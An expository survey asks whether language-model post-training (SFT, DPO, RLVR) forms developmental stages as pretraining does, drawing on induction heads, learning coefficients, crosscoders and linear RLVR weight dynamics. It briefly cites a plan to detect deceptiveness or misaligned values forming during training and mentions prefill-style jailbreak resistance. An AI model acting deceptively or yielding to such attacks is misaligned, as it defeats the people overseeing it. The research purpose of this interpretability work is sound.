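# Whether post-training of language models passes through developmental stages like those of pretraining

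## What post-training is, and what would count as a stage in it

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. In pretraining, a neural network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training uses far less data to turn the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests or reasons at length before it replies.

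Researchers have compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from pretraining and found that a model's internal structure appears to form in stages. Does post-training also pass through stages, or does it gradually adjust what pretraining produced?

The answer matters for safety because post-training is where developers try to instil the behaviour they want, and where unwanted behaviour can take hold. If post-training has stages, someone watching the run could look for the moments when new behaviour forms. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) hoped to detect when a network's structure changes during any kind of training, trace the change to a subset of the weights and, ideally, intervene or abort the run before deceptiveness or misaligned values form. They noted that this plan might fail if sudden changes were too rare,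 with most structures forming gradually and leaving no marker, or too frequent for anyone to pick out the important ones. If post-training is smooth, it has the first problem, but observers can extrapolate its slow trends, which they could not do if the changes were sudden.

### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole pipeline in *Olmo 3*. The post-training half follows the sequence that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used in *Tülu 3*, an earlier project at the institute. They started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then used direct preference optimization (DPO), then a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards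 (RLVR).

Each of these is a recipe step, a part of the pipeline with its own data and its own objective. Much of the literature calls recipe steps "stages". *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), which reports training over 100 models to study the effect of choices at each "stage", uses the word for pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. An engineer decides when a recipe step ends. The word "stage" is more useful for a period of development in the model itself, whose boundaries can easily differ from those of the recipe steps.

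Olmo 3 is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Training reduces a loss called cross-entropy, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the actual next token. Mid-training keeps this objective but changes the data to 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter run on long documents follows. The mid-training data includes instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so even the "base" model has already been trained on some data of the kind used there.

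SFT trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Its loss is still next-token cross-entropy, usually computed only on the response tokens. SFT for Olmo 3 Think 7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, made two passes over about 2.3 million examples, most of them with long reasoning traces that other models had written.

DPO needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to such pairs and then trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is dispensable. The best policy for that older problem has a known form, in which the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the response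 has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves a loss on the language model alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The function $h(y)$ is the log of the ratio between the probability of response $y$ under $\pi_\theta$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighted by how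 wrongly the model currently orders the pair. At the start the model equals its reference, so every pair has weight one half. As the model learns to order a pair correctly, the weight shrinks, so updates on that pair automatically get smaller.

Ettinger and colleagues took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. A development checkpoint started with an average score of 70.3. Training it to imitate the preferred responses lowered its score to 64.5, while training it with DPO on the pairs raised the score to 72.9. The same preferred responses helped or harmed the model depending on the training objective, which is one reason not to treat post-training as a single process.

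In RLVR the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a result with the known solution or by running code against test cases. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states for rewards of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong):

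$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage likelier and those of the others less likely, within a limit on how much any one update can count. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Olmo 3 leaves out the division, because it inflates the advantages on very easy and very hard problems; the figures are then 0.75 and −0.25. (Its reinforcement learning also goes a little beyond RLVR proper, since another language model grades the chat answers.)

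If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. A problem the model has always failed therefore has no effect on it until a sampled answer succeeds. SFT has no such threshold, because every example produces a gradient. The threshold is a possible source of late and sudden gains in reinforcement learning.

The scores of Olmo 3 Think 7B after each recipe step show how easily a pipeline can look like development:

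| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |

Programming improves with DPO and then stops improving, while instruction following gets slightly worse and then much better. These changes across three checkpoints may not be developmental stages, because the engineers changed the data and the objective at each step. Within the reinforcement learning step, Ettinger and colleagues report that reward rose steadily in all domains, at different rates. This is only weak evidence against stages, because an average over thousands of prompts can rise smoothly even if individual skills appear suddenly at different times.

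### Four tests for a stage

A stage is a period of training bounded by changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that the training schedule does not impose. This definition is too abstract to apply directly to real runs, so we rely mainly on four more concrete tests.

The schedule test checks whether the boundary merely coincides with a switch of data, objective or optimizer settings. Several of these tend to change at once, so a jump just after a switch could have many ordinary explanations. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which takes a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model from mid-training through to RLVR, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) drops from 0.1 in mid-training to zero in SFT. Researchers can test for such effects by moving the switch, either by lengthening SFT or omitting DPO, and seeing whether the boundary moves with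 it. Ettinger and colleagues trained some suitable variants, though to compare scores rather than to look for stages. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model in some runs, and in one comparison they applied it to the SFT model with and without DPO in between.

Under the joint-change test, behaviour and internal structure have to change together. A jump in a benchmark score alone may come from the scoring, as when answers improve gradually until they pass a strict checker. A shift in the weights that doesn't affect behaviour may be a rearrangement that serves no function. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this standard to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They located stage boundaries from the geometry of the loss, partly using the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure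 of how complex a solution is. They then checked the stages against separate measures of behaviour and structure.

The order test requires the same sequence across random seeds, because a sequence that appears in one run but not the next is an accident of that run. In post-training, the seed typically determines the order of the data and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model samples. The test is weaker for post-training than for pretraining because post-training runs usually start from the same base model and may agree only for that reason, whereas pretraining runs with different seeds start from different random weights. Agreement between post-training runs that start from separately pretrained base models would be much stronger evidence.

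The last test is the simpler-account test, which requires a stage to explain something that one steadily growing quantity does not. Suppose the log-odds of some behaviour, such as refusing a certain request, rise at a constant rate from −10 to +10 over a run. The probability of refusal then stays below 12% for the first two fifths of the run, climbs to 88% in the next fifth and levels off. This shape, called an S-curve, can therefore appear without any change of mechanism.

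### Loose and strict phase transitions

Researchers often describe sudden changes in training as phase transitions, a term from physics. They use it loosely for any S-shaped curve, or strictly for a jump from one kind of solution to another. A reader questioned the term in October 2023, in the discussion under the post that launched Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to the ideas in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. The reader objected that large networks clearly show S-shaped loss curves, but that they knew of no clear case of a phase transition in the physicist's strict sense. The objection included the field's favourite example, induction heads, which are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. An induction head works only if several weight matrices are right at the same time, and that alone may produce the curve.

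Two weights are enough to see why. Let a model have to learn $u$ and $v$ such that $uv = 1$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2$, and let both start small and equal. Under gradient descent with very small steps the product $p = uv$ obeys

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p),$$

which is the standard equation of an S-curve. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both crawl while both are small, and then each speeds the other up.

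Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the agenda's founders, replied that there are two more precise notions. In a dynamical transition, one critical point of the loss (a place where the gradient is zero) influences the path of training at first, and another does so later. The example with two weights qualifies, since it leaves the flat spot at $u = v = 0$ and ends where $uv = 1$. A Bayesian transition occurs in an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible weights. When the number of examples passes some critical value, the belief shifts abruptly from one region of weights to another. Murfet granted that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy size, but he was reasonably confident that they exist.

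The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies fully to post-training, where a reward curve is often all that is recorded. An S-shaped reward curve is a phase transition in the loose sense, but it doesn't establish whether there is one in the strict sense. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* concedes a further gap. Physics has no notion of a phase transition in a single particle, and one training run is rather like a single particle. The paper presents the claim that most of the sudden changes people see in training are genuine transitions as a conjecture to test.

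"Developmental interpretability" now has two meanings. In the narrow sense, it is based on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Researchers replace the actual training process with an idealised Bayesian learner, derive predictions and measuring instruments such as the LLC from the theory, and apply them to the real training run. Many people now use the term for the broader and older practice of applying any interpretability method to a series of checkpoints. One such method is the crosscoder, a dictionary of a model's internal features fitted jointly to several checkpoints to distinguish new features from shared ones. Researchers in the narrow programme expect transitions to organise learning. Crosscoders don't depend on that expectation and can detect gradual change as readily as sudden change, so a negative finding from one is evidence against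 stages but not direct evidence against singular learning theory.

### Three views of post-training

One view is that post-training drifts smoothly in a direction set early, perhaps because the model stays close to its linear approximation at the starting weights (the lazy regime). Neighbouring checkpoints should then differ only slightly and in much the same direction, and it should be possible to forecast later checkpoints fairly well from early ones. A second view is that post-training, especially reinforcement learning, has abrupt transitions of its own. Behaviour and internal structure should then reorganise together over a few neighbouring checkpoints in the middle of a recipe step, while the data and objective stay the same, and they should do so in an order that recurs across seeds. The third view is that the model does go through stages, but the recipe imposes them. Checkpoints should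 then change sharply just after each switch of data or objective and little in between, and the changes should move if engineers move the switch.

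## The stages found in pretraining

The evidence that pretraining has stages is uneven. It is strongest for a single mechanism, the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads form abruptly and early in training in transformers of every size they studied, except those with only one layer.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

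A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds information to these vectors. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. At each position, a head gives every earlier position a score and copies information mainly from the positions with the highest scores. Each score depends only on the vectors at the current position and the earlier one.

An induction head makes a token more likely to be predicted next if it followed the current token earlier in the text. For example, if each word is one token and a story that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely.

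1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies into each token's vector the identity of the token before it. The vector at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the new "Mrs", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, gives a high score to any position whose vector records a preceding "Mrs".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

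This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data. It needs two layers because a single head cannot score a position by the token before it.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by how much lower its average loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats (units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The training loss, which falls more and more slowly during the rest of training, also briefly fell faster in this window, producing a bump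 in the loss curve.

No change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay coincides with the window, so the result passes the schedule test. It also does well on the joint-change test, because Olsson and colleagues intervened as well as observing. They changed the architecture so that each head could score a position partly by the token before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise lack the gain from context, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads at test time removed almost all of the gain. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

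The order test is harder to judge. Nearly all the models processed the same tokens in the same order, so the fact that they changed at the same time is weaker evidence than it looks. However, some small models trained on a different dataset changed in the same way.

After the window, models were better at predicting names that repeated an earlier sequence, but worse at "Mrs Potter" when every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". A general improvement in prediction would not explain this pattern, so a new mechanism formed, though not necessarily through a phase transition in the strict sense. If anything, the change of architecture supports the more modest explanation that several parts have to be right at once, since the gain came sooner when models needed only one of the two heads.

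### The local learning coefficient

Olsson and colleagues knew which mechanism to look for. Researchers who study post-training often don't, so they would benefit from a method that finds stages without that knowledge, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is the main candidate.

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent $\lambda$ with which this volume shrinks:

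$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda(w^*)}$$

(Some minima need an extra logarithmic factor.) For two weights with loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the LLC is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the LLC is ¼, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the volume. The weights at this second minimum can change in more ways without raising the loss much, so specifying it takes less precision. In this sense, a low LLC means a simple solution. If the loss curves upwards like a parabola in all $d$ directions, the LLC is $d/2$, half the number of weights. Many directions in a neural network's weight space hardly affect the loss, so the number of weights is a poor guide to its LLC.

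The connection with stages comes from the idealised Bayesian learner, which compares whole regions of weights. For $n$ examples, the free energy of a region $W^*$ around $w^*$ is approximately

$$F_n(W^*) \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda(w^*)\log n,$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on the examples. The learner's belief concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. The first term favours accuracy and the second favours simplicity, but the first grows faster with $n$. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another and an LLC 10 higher. The learner favours the simpler solution until $0.001n$ exceeds $10 \log n$, which happens at about 117,000 examples, and then belief moves to the more accurate one. This is a Bayesian transition in Murfet's sense. Gradient descent is a different process, and the theory doesn't yet say when it should behave similarly.

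To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, researchers start from its weights and take a series of small random steps. Each step combines a gradient step on a small batch of data, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some Gaussian noise. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_w[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\,\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the weights visited and $\beta$, normally $1/\log n$, controls how strongly the loss confines the steps. If wandering around barely raises the loss, the estimate is low. The factor $n\beta$ converts the rise in loss into an exponent. When volume grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$, the excess loss of the sampled weights follows a gamma distribution whose mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

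The LLC is defined at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. In practice, the estimates are still stable if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough, though why this works is an open problem. The theory also assumes that the loss is a negative log likelihood, so using the LLC in reinforcement learning needs a separate justification.

### Five stages in a small language model

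In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024, previously titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They put a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
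|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one (bigrams) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns frequent sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the gain from context appears |
| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

The data and objective stayed the same, so a change in either cannot explain the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated the run with five seeds, which changed the starting weights and the batch order, and LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five. This is much better evidence on the order test than agreement among runs on identical data, though it comes from a very small model. LM5 split into further stages in three of the five runs, but LLC estimates are noisy late in training, so those divisions are weak evidence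 of real stages.

The first four stages pass the joint-change test, at least approximately. Structure sometimes changed before behaviour did. During LM2, for example, the heads of the future induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. LM5 doesn't pass, because neither behaviour nor structure changed much. Where the boundaries fall depends somewhat on how far apart the checkpoints are, how much the curve is smoothed and how flat it must be to count as level.

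The LLC falls during LM3 and rises again later, so one steadily growing quantity would not account for these results. The Bayesian example above, in which a more complex solution replaces a simpler one, would not account for them either. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may cause the fall, but they leave it unexplained.

A controlled experiment gives a cleaner example of one solution replacing another. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities that the model must infer from the sequence. The models first gave every token equal probability. They then predicted tokens according to their frequency in the sequence, which is better but still wrong, before changing rapidly to the correct solution based on pairs.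 The researchers also found evidence that the availability of the simpler solution delayed the correct one. A bare S-curve has no such intermediate solution, so this result does well on the simpler-account test.

### Following features across checkpoints

For larger models, researchers have used crosscoders to follow features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation vector for token $x$ at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

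$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}}.$$

A single list of feature strengths $f(x)$, most of them zero, has to reconstruct the activations at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint has its own decoder $W^\theta_{\text{dec}}$ with one vector per feature. Training penalises long decoder vectors for active features, so a feature's vector shrinks almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. The vector's length therefore tracks how far the feature has formed, and a change in its direction between checkpoints shows that the feature has rotated.

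In both models, most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. The loss had already fallen steeply by then, mainly because the models had learned the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, much as in LM1. Around step 1,000, features rotated sharply, to nearly right angles with their earlier directions, and afterwards they rotated slowly. Most of these features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Even within a stage, some features appeared abruptly and others grew gradually.

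Features appeared in the same order in Pythia-6.9B as in the small model, but the timing matches less well. Previous-token features arose between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, and induction features mostly between 20 and 200 billion, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads forming in a window that closed at 5 billion. Both findings could be right if heads learn to copy early and features that depend on copying accumulate for long afterwards. The "induction stage" would then have a fairly clear beginning but no clear end.

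Ge and colleagues also connected features to behaviour. For tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features largely restored it. This helps with the joint-change test. The schedule test is more of a problem, because Pythia's learning rate ramps up over the first 1% of training, about 1,430 steps, and the turning point at step 1,000 falls inside this ramp in both models. That may be a coincidence, but finding out would require training with a different ramp.

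Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared models with about 1 billion parameters from three families. They located transitions by plotting accuracy on subject–verb agreement alongside the similarity of middle-layer activations at different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. They then trained crosscoders on checkpoints around the transitions. Early features responded to word fragments, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to categories, such as plural nouns for people.

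Pythia-1B's accuracy was stable after 4 billion tokens, but many of the features that mattered for agreement at the end of training, at 286 billion, had mattered little at 4 billion. The features changed while accuracy did not, which fails the joint-change test, though perhaps only because the benchmark was too easy to show further progress. Bayazit and colleagues also chose checkpoints where something had visibly changed, so their crosscoders can describe what differs across a boundary but are weak evidence that the boundary exists.

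### Whether the stages hold at larger scale

Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025), in *Triple Phase Transitions*, looked for transitions in three models with about 7 billion parameters: OLMo-2, OLMo-0724 and the Japanese-English model LLM-jp. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions and measured how well a linear function of each model's activations predicted the brain activity of six people watching films. Both measures rose at first. Then accuracy on the questions stalled and the match with brain activity worsened. Finally, accuracy rose sharply and the match partly recovered.

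| Models | Training tokens | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers of many sizes (Olsson and colleagues) | 2.5–5 billion | Induction heads formed |
| Pythia-160M and 6.9B (Ge and colleagues) | about 2 billion | Most features began to form |
| Pythia-1B (Bayazit and colleagues) | 128 million to 4 billion | Agreement accuracy and activations |
| OLMo-1B (Bayazit and colleagues) | 2, 4 and 33 billion | Agreement accuracy and activations |
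| BLOOM-1B (Bayazit and colleagues) | 6 and 55 billion | Agreement accuracy and activations |
| Three 7B models (Nakagi and colleagues) | 1–10 billion, 10–300 billion, then beyond 300 billion | Benchmark accuracy rose, stalled and rose again |

Every row in the table has a major change within the first 10 billion tokens. After that, the timing of changes differs between rows, and the later transitions seem to depend heavily on what one measures.

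The three 7B models come from separate pretraining runs on different data, so their agreement is some evidence on the order test. Their internals and behaviour also changed over the same broad periods, and a single growing quantity can't easily explain a temporary fall in the match with brain activity. However, Nakagi and colleagues focused on the layers that changed most between checkpoints, which made them more likely to find transitions. The first rise in accuracy may also mostly reflect the models starting to answer in the required format. The schedule test remains open without experiments that vary the learning-rate schedule.

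### Moving back and forth

The evidence so far fits a one-way sequence from simple mechanisms to more general ones. But Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that behaviour late in pretraining does not follow such a sequence. They tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), another model family with public data and checkpoints.

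In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the pattern. After three such examples, a model that continues the pattern answers "68 − 60" with 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. They also found it in other tests, including one where the prompt reverses the usual labels for positive and negative film reviews, and one where the model must infer from scattered biographical facts which historical figure it is answering as. The 32B model named one such figure correctly about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

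Several simple explanations for the hopping fail. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was stable across the same checkpoints, so the models were not fluctuating at everything. A single further training step barely changed the answers, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the hopping without removing it. The training recipe did not change either, since all the checkpoints come from general pretraining on randomly shuffled data. The data still seems to matter, though. When Wen and colleagues continued training a 32B checkpoint on text selected to favour either the pattern or the subtraction, its behaviour settled in the intended direction. Chance differences between successive windows of data might therefore be enough to cause a hop.

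Mode-hopping passes the schedule test but does poorly on the other three tests for stages. The hops have no recurring order within a run, and a checkpoint that generalizes well on one dataset often does badly on another. The correlation between results on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, though correlations were generally higher in larger models. Mode-hopping also lacks the internal evidence that the joint-change test requires. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, but their evidence is mostly behavioural. The measures of internal complexity they tried, including effective rank, predicted generalization little better than a random baseline.

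The hops may also have a simpler explanation, since accuracy can jump when the odds between two competing answers cross even. Wen and colleagues reply that the hops remain when they plot the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. But with two possible answers, that difference is itself an S-shaped function of the log-odds, rising from −0.76 to +0.76 as the log-odds go from −2 to +2. A fairly modest drift back and forth around even odds could therefore still look like a sudden hop.

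The early part of the one-way sequence holds up, but these results undermine the idea that a model moves permanently from shallow solutions to general ones. Nothing in them suggests that induction heads dissolve and form again, and most of the features in Pythia persisted once they had formed. Olmo 3 is also unlikely to have lost the ability to subtract and rebuilt it to almost exactly the same level within 40 billion tokens. More likely, the mechanism was there throughout and its influence on the answer changed, which would make mode-hopping a case of reweighting. Mechanisms may accumulate in a fairly stable order while their relative influence on behaviour keeps changing. Larger models generalized more often, but they still hopped between modes on harder tasks.

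The hopping can carry over into post-training. Wen and colleagues took two checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, from 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, and gave both the same fine-tuning on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint, which had done better on their tests, then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 29.8% for the later one. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint also scored 53% against 21% on resisting attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer. A difference between two post-training runs may therefore reflect when pretraining stopped, even if the base models look equally capable on standard benchmarks.

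## The view that post-training is a smooth drift in a direction set early

If when pretraining stops can affect how a model behaves after post-training, the starting weights may also determine the direction in which post-training moves them. The best evidence for this comes from RLVR, where several groups have saved the weights throughout a run and found that the weights move along nearly straight lines.

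### Fitting a line to every weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a separate straight line to each weight across the checkpoints of a run. Let $w_t$ be the weight's value at step $t$, $\hat{w}_t = a + bt$ the best-fitting line and $\bar{w}$ the weight's average over the run. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (w_t - \hat{w}_t)^2}{\sum_t (w_t - \bar{w})^2},$$

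which is 1 if the weight moves at a perfectly constant rate and 0 if the line does no better than the average. They left out weights that never changed. That may be most of them, since according to *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reinforcement learning often updates only 5 to 20% of a model's weights.

The main run applied GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1 model. The median R² was 0.845, and 79% of the weights had an R² above 0.7.

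The model's outputs changed almost as linearly. Wang and colleagues had the starting model write 64 answers to each problem from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. They then measured the log-probability of every token in these fixed answers at each checkpoint. The median R² for these token trajectories was 0.831. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. The tokens whose probability changed most also tended to change most linearly, and the probabilities of tokens in routine arithmetic hardly changed.

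The full set has 12 reinforcement learning runs, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, plus one SFT run for comparison. The median R² for weights was between 0.73 and 0.87 in all 12. These are some of the runs:

| Starting model | Training | Median R², weights | Median R², tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (main run) | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| The same | GRPO, learning rate 10 times higher | 0.835 | 0.783 |
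| The same | GRPO, plain gradient descent as optimizer | 0.810 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-8B base | GRPO | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO on instruction following | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 0.750 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 0.426 | 0.344 |

### How much an R² of 0.7 allows

An R² threshold of 0.7 is low enough to include weights that change abruptly. A weight that stays constant for the first half of a run, then jumps to a new value and stays there, has an R² of 0.75. The jump can come anywhere between about 37% and 63% of the way through the run and still give an R² above 0.7. A weight that moves steadily until halfway and then stops has an R² of 0.8. So the fact that most weights clear the threshold is not, by itself, evidence against an abrupt transition in the middle of a recipe step.

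A line fitted to a random walk, in which each step is independent of the last, has an R² of about 0.44 on average, however long the walk is. The R² values for the reinforcement learning runs are well above this, so their weights drift rather than wander at random. The SFT run's R² is about the same as a random walk's.

There is also direct evidence that the speed of the drift varies. *PRISM* (2026), a study of mid-training, includes reinforcement learning runs of 960 steps on two model families, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H. The weights covered most of their distance from the starting point in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the distance grew more slowly. The path could still be straight, because distance alone doesn't reveal direction, but the speed wasn't constant. Benchmark scores also rose fastest early on.

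### One direction per weight matrix

Another line of work looks at whole weight matrices. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a matrix after and before training. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input, $v_i$, and adds to one direction in its output, $u_i$. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest piece of each matrix (the rank-1 component), enlarged it to the size of the full update and added it to the base model. On average, the result had 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy. They describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but it is a share of the final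 accuracy. If training had raised a score from 60 to 80, 99.17% of the final accuracy would be 79.3, or about 97% of the gain, which is still a large share for one direction per matrix.

The enlargement matters because the rank-1 component is only a small part of what training changed. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested what the rest does by removing it from finished models. In the four models that had received only RLVR, most scores for instruction following, general knowledge and safety fell. For example, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 77.4 to 73.2 on SafetyBench. One direction may be enough for mathematics, but it misses other effects of reinforcement learning, including some on behaviour that matters for safety.

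Cai and colleagues also report that the rank-1 component evolves linearly, with an average R² of 0.914. This R² comes from a regression that predicts each checkpoint's accuracy from its vector $u_1$, so it does not measure change over time. The vectors have thousands of entries, and if there are far fewer checkpoints than entries, such a regression fits well even when the vectors are random. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a straight path.

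Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, made the more relevant measurement. They found a single direction for each weight matrix over the whole run, and measured how far the weights had moved along it at each of 500 steps. In a run from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this distance grew almost linearly with the training step (R² above 0.98 for most matrices).

An R² of 0.98 is hard to reconcile with a jump shared by a whole matrix, which would give at most about 0.75. It is weaker evidence against wandering, because the method picks out the direction along which the path looks simplest. In a random walk with very many dimensions, the best single direction accounts for about 81% of the variance, and a straight line fits the movement along it with an R² of 0.96. For one representative matrix, Wei and colleagues report that the best direction accounts for 81.4% of the variance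 within the top five directions, compared with about 84% for a random walk.

The two kinds of measurement together are stronger evidence of smooth drift than either is alone. Individual weights move too steadily to be following a random walk, and the growth of the dominant directions shows no sign of a large jump. But neither measurement would detect a change confined to a few weights, which may be all a new mechanism needs.

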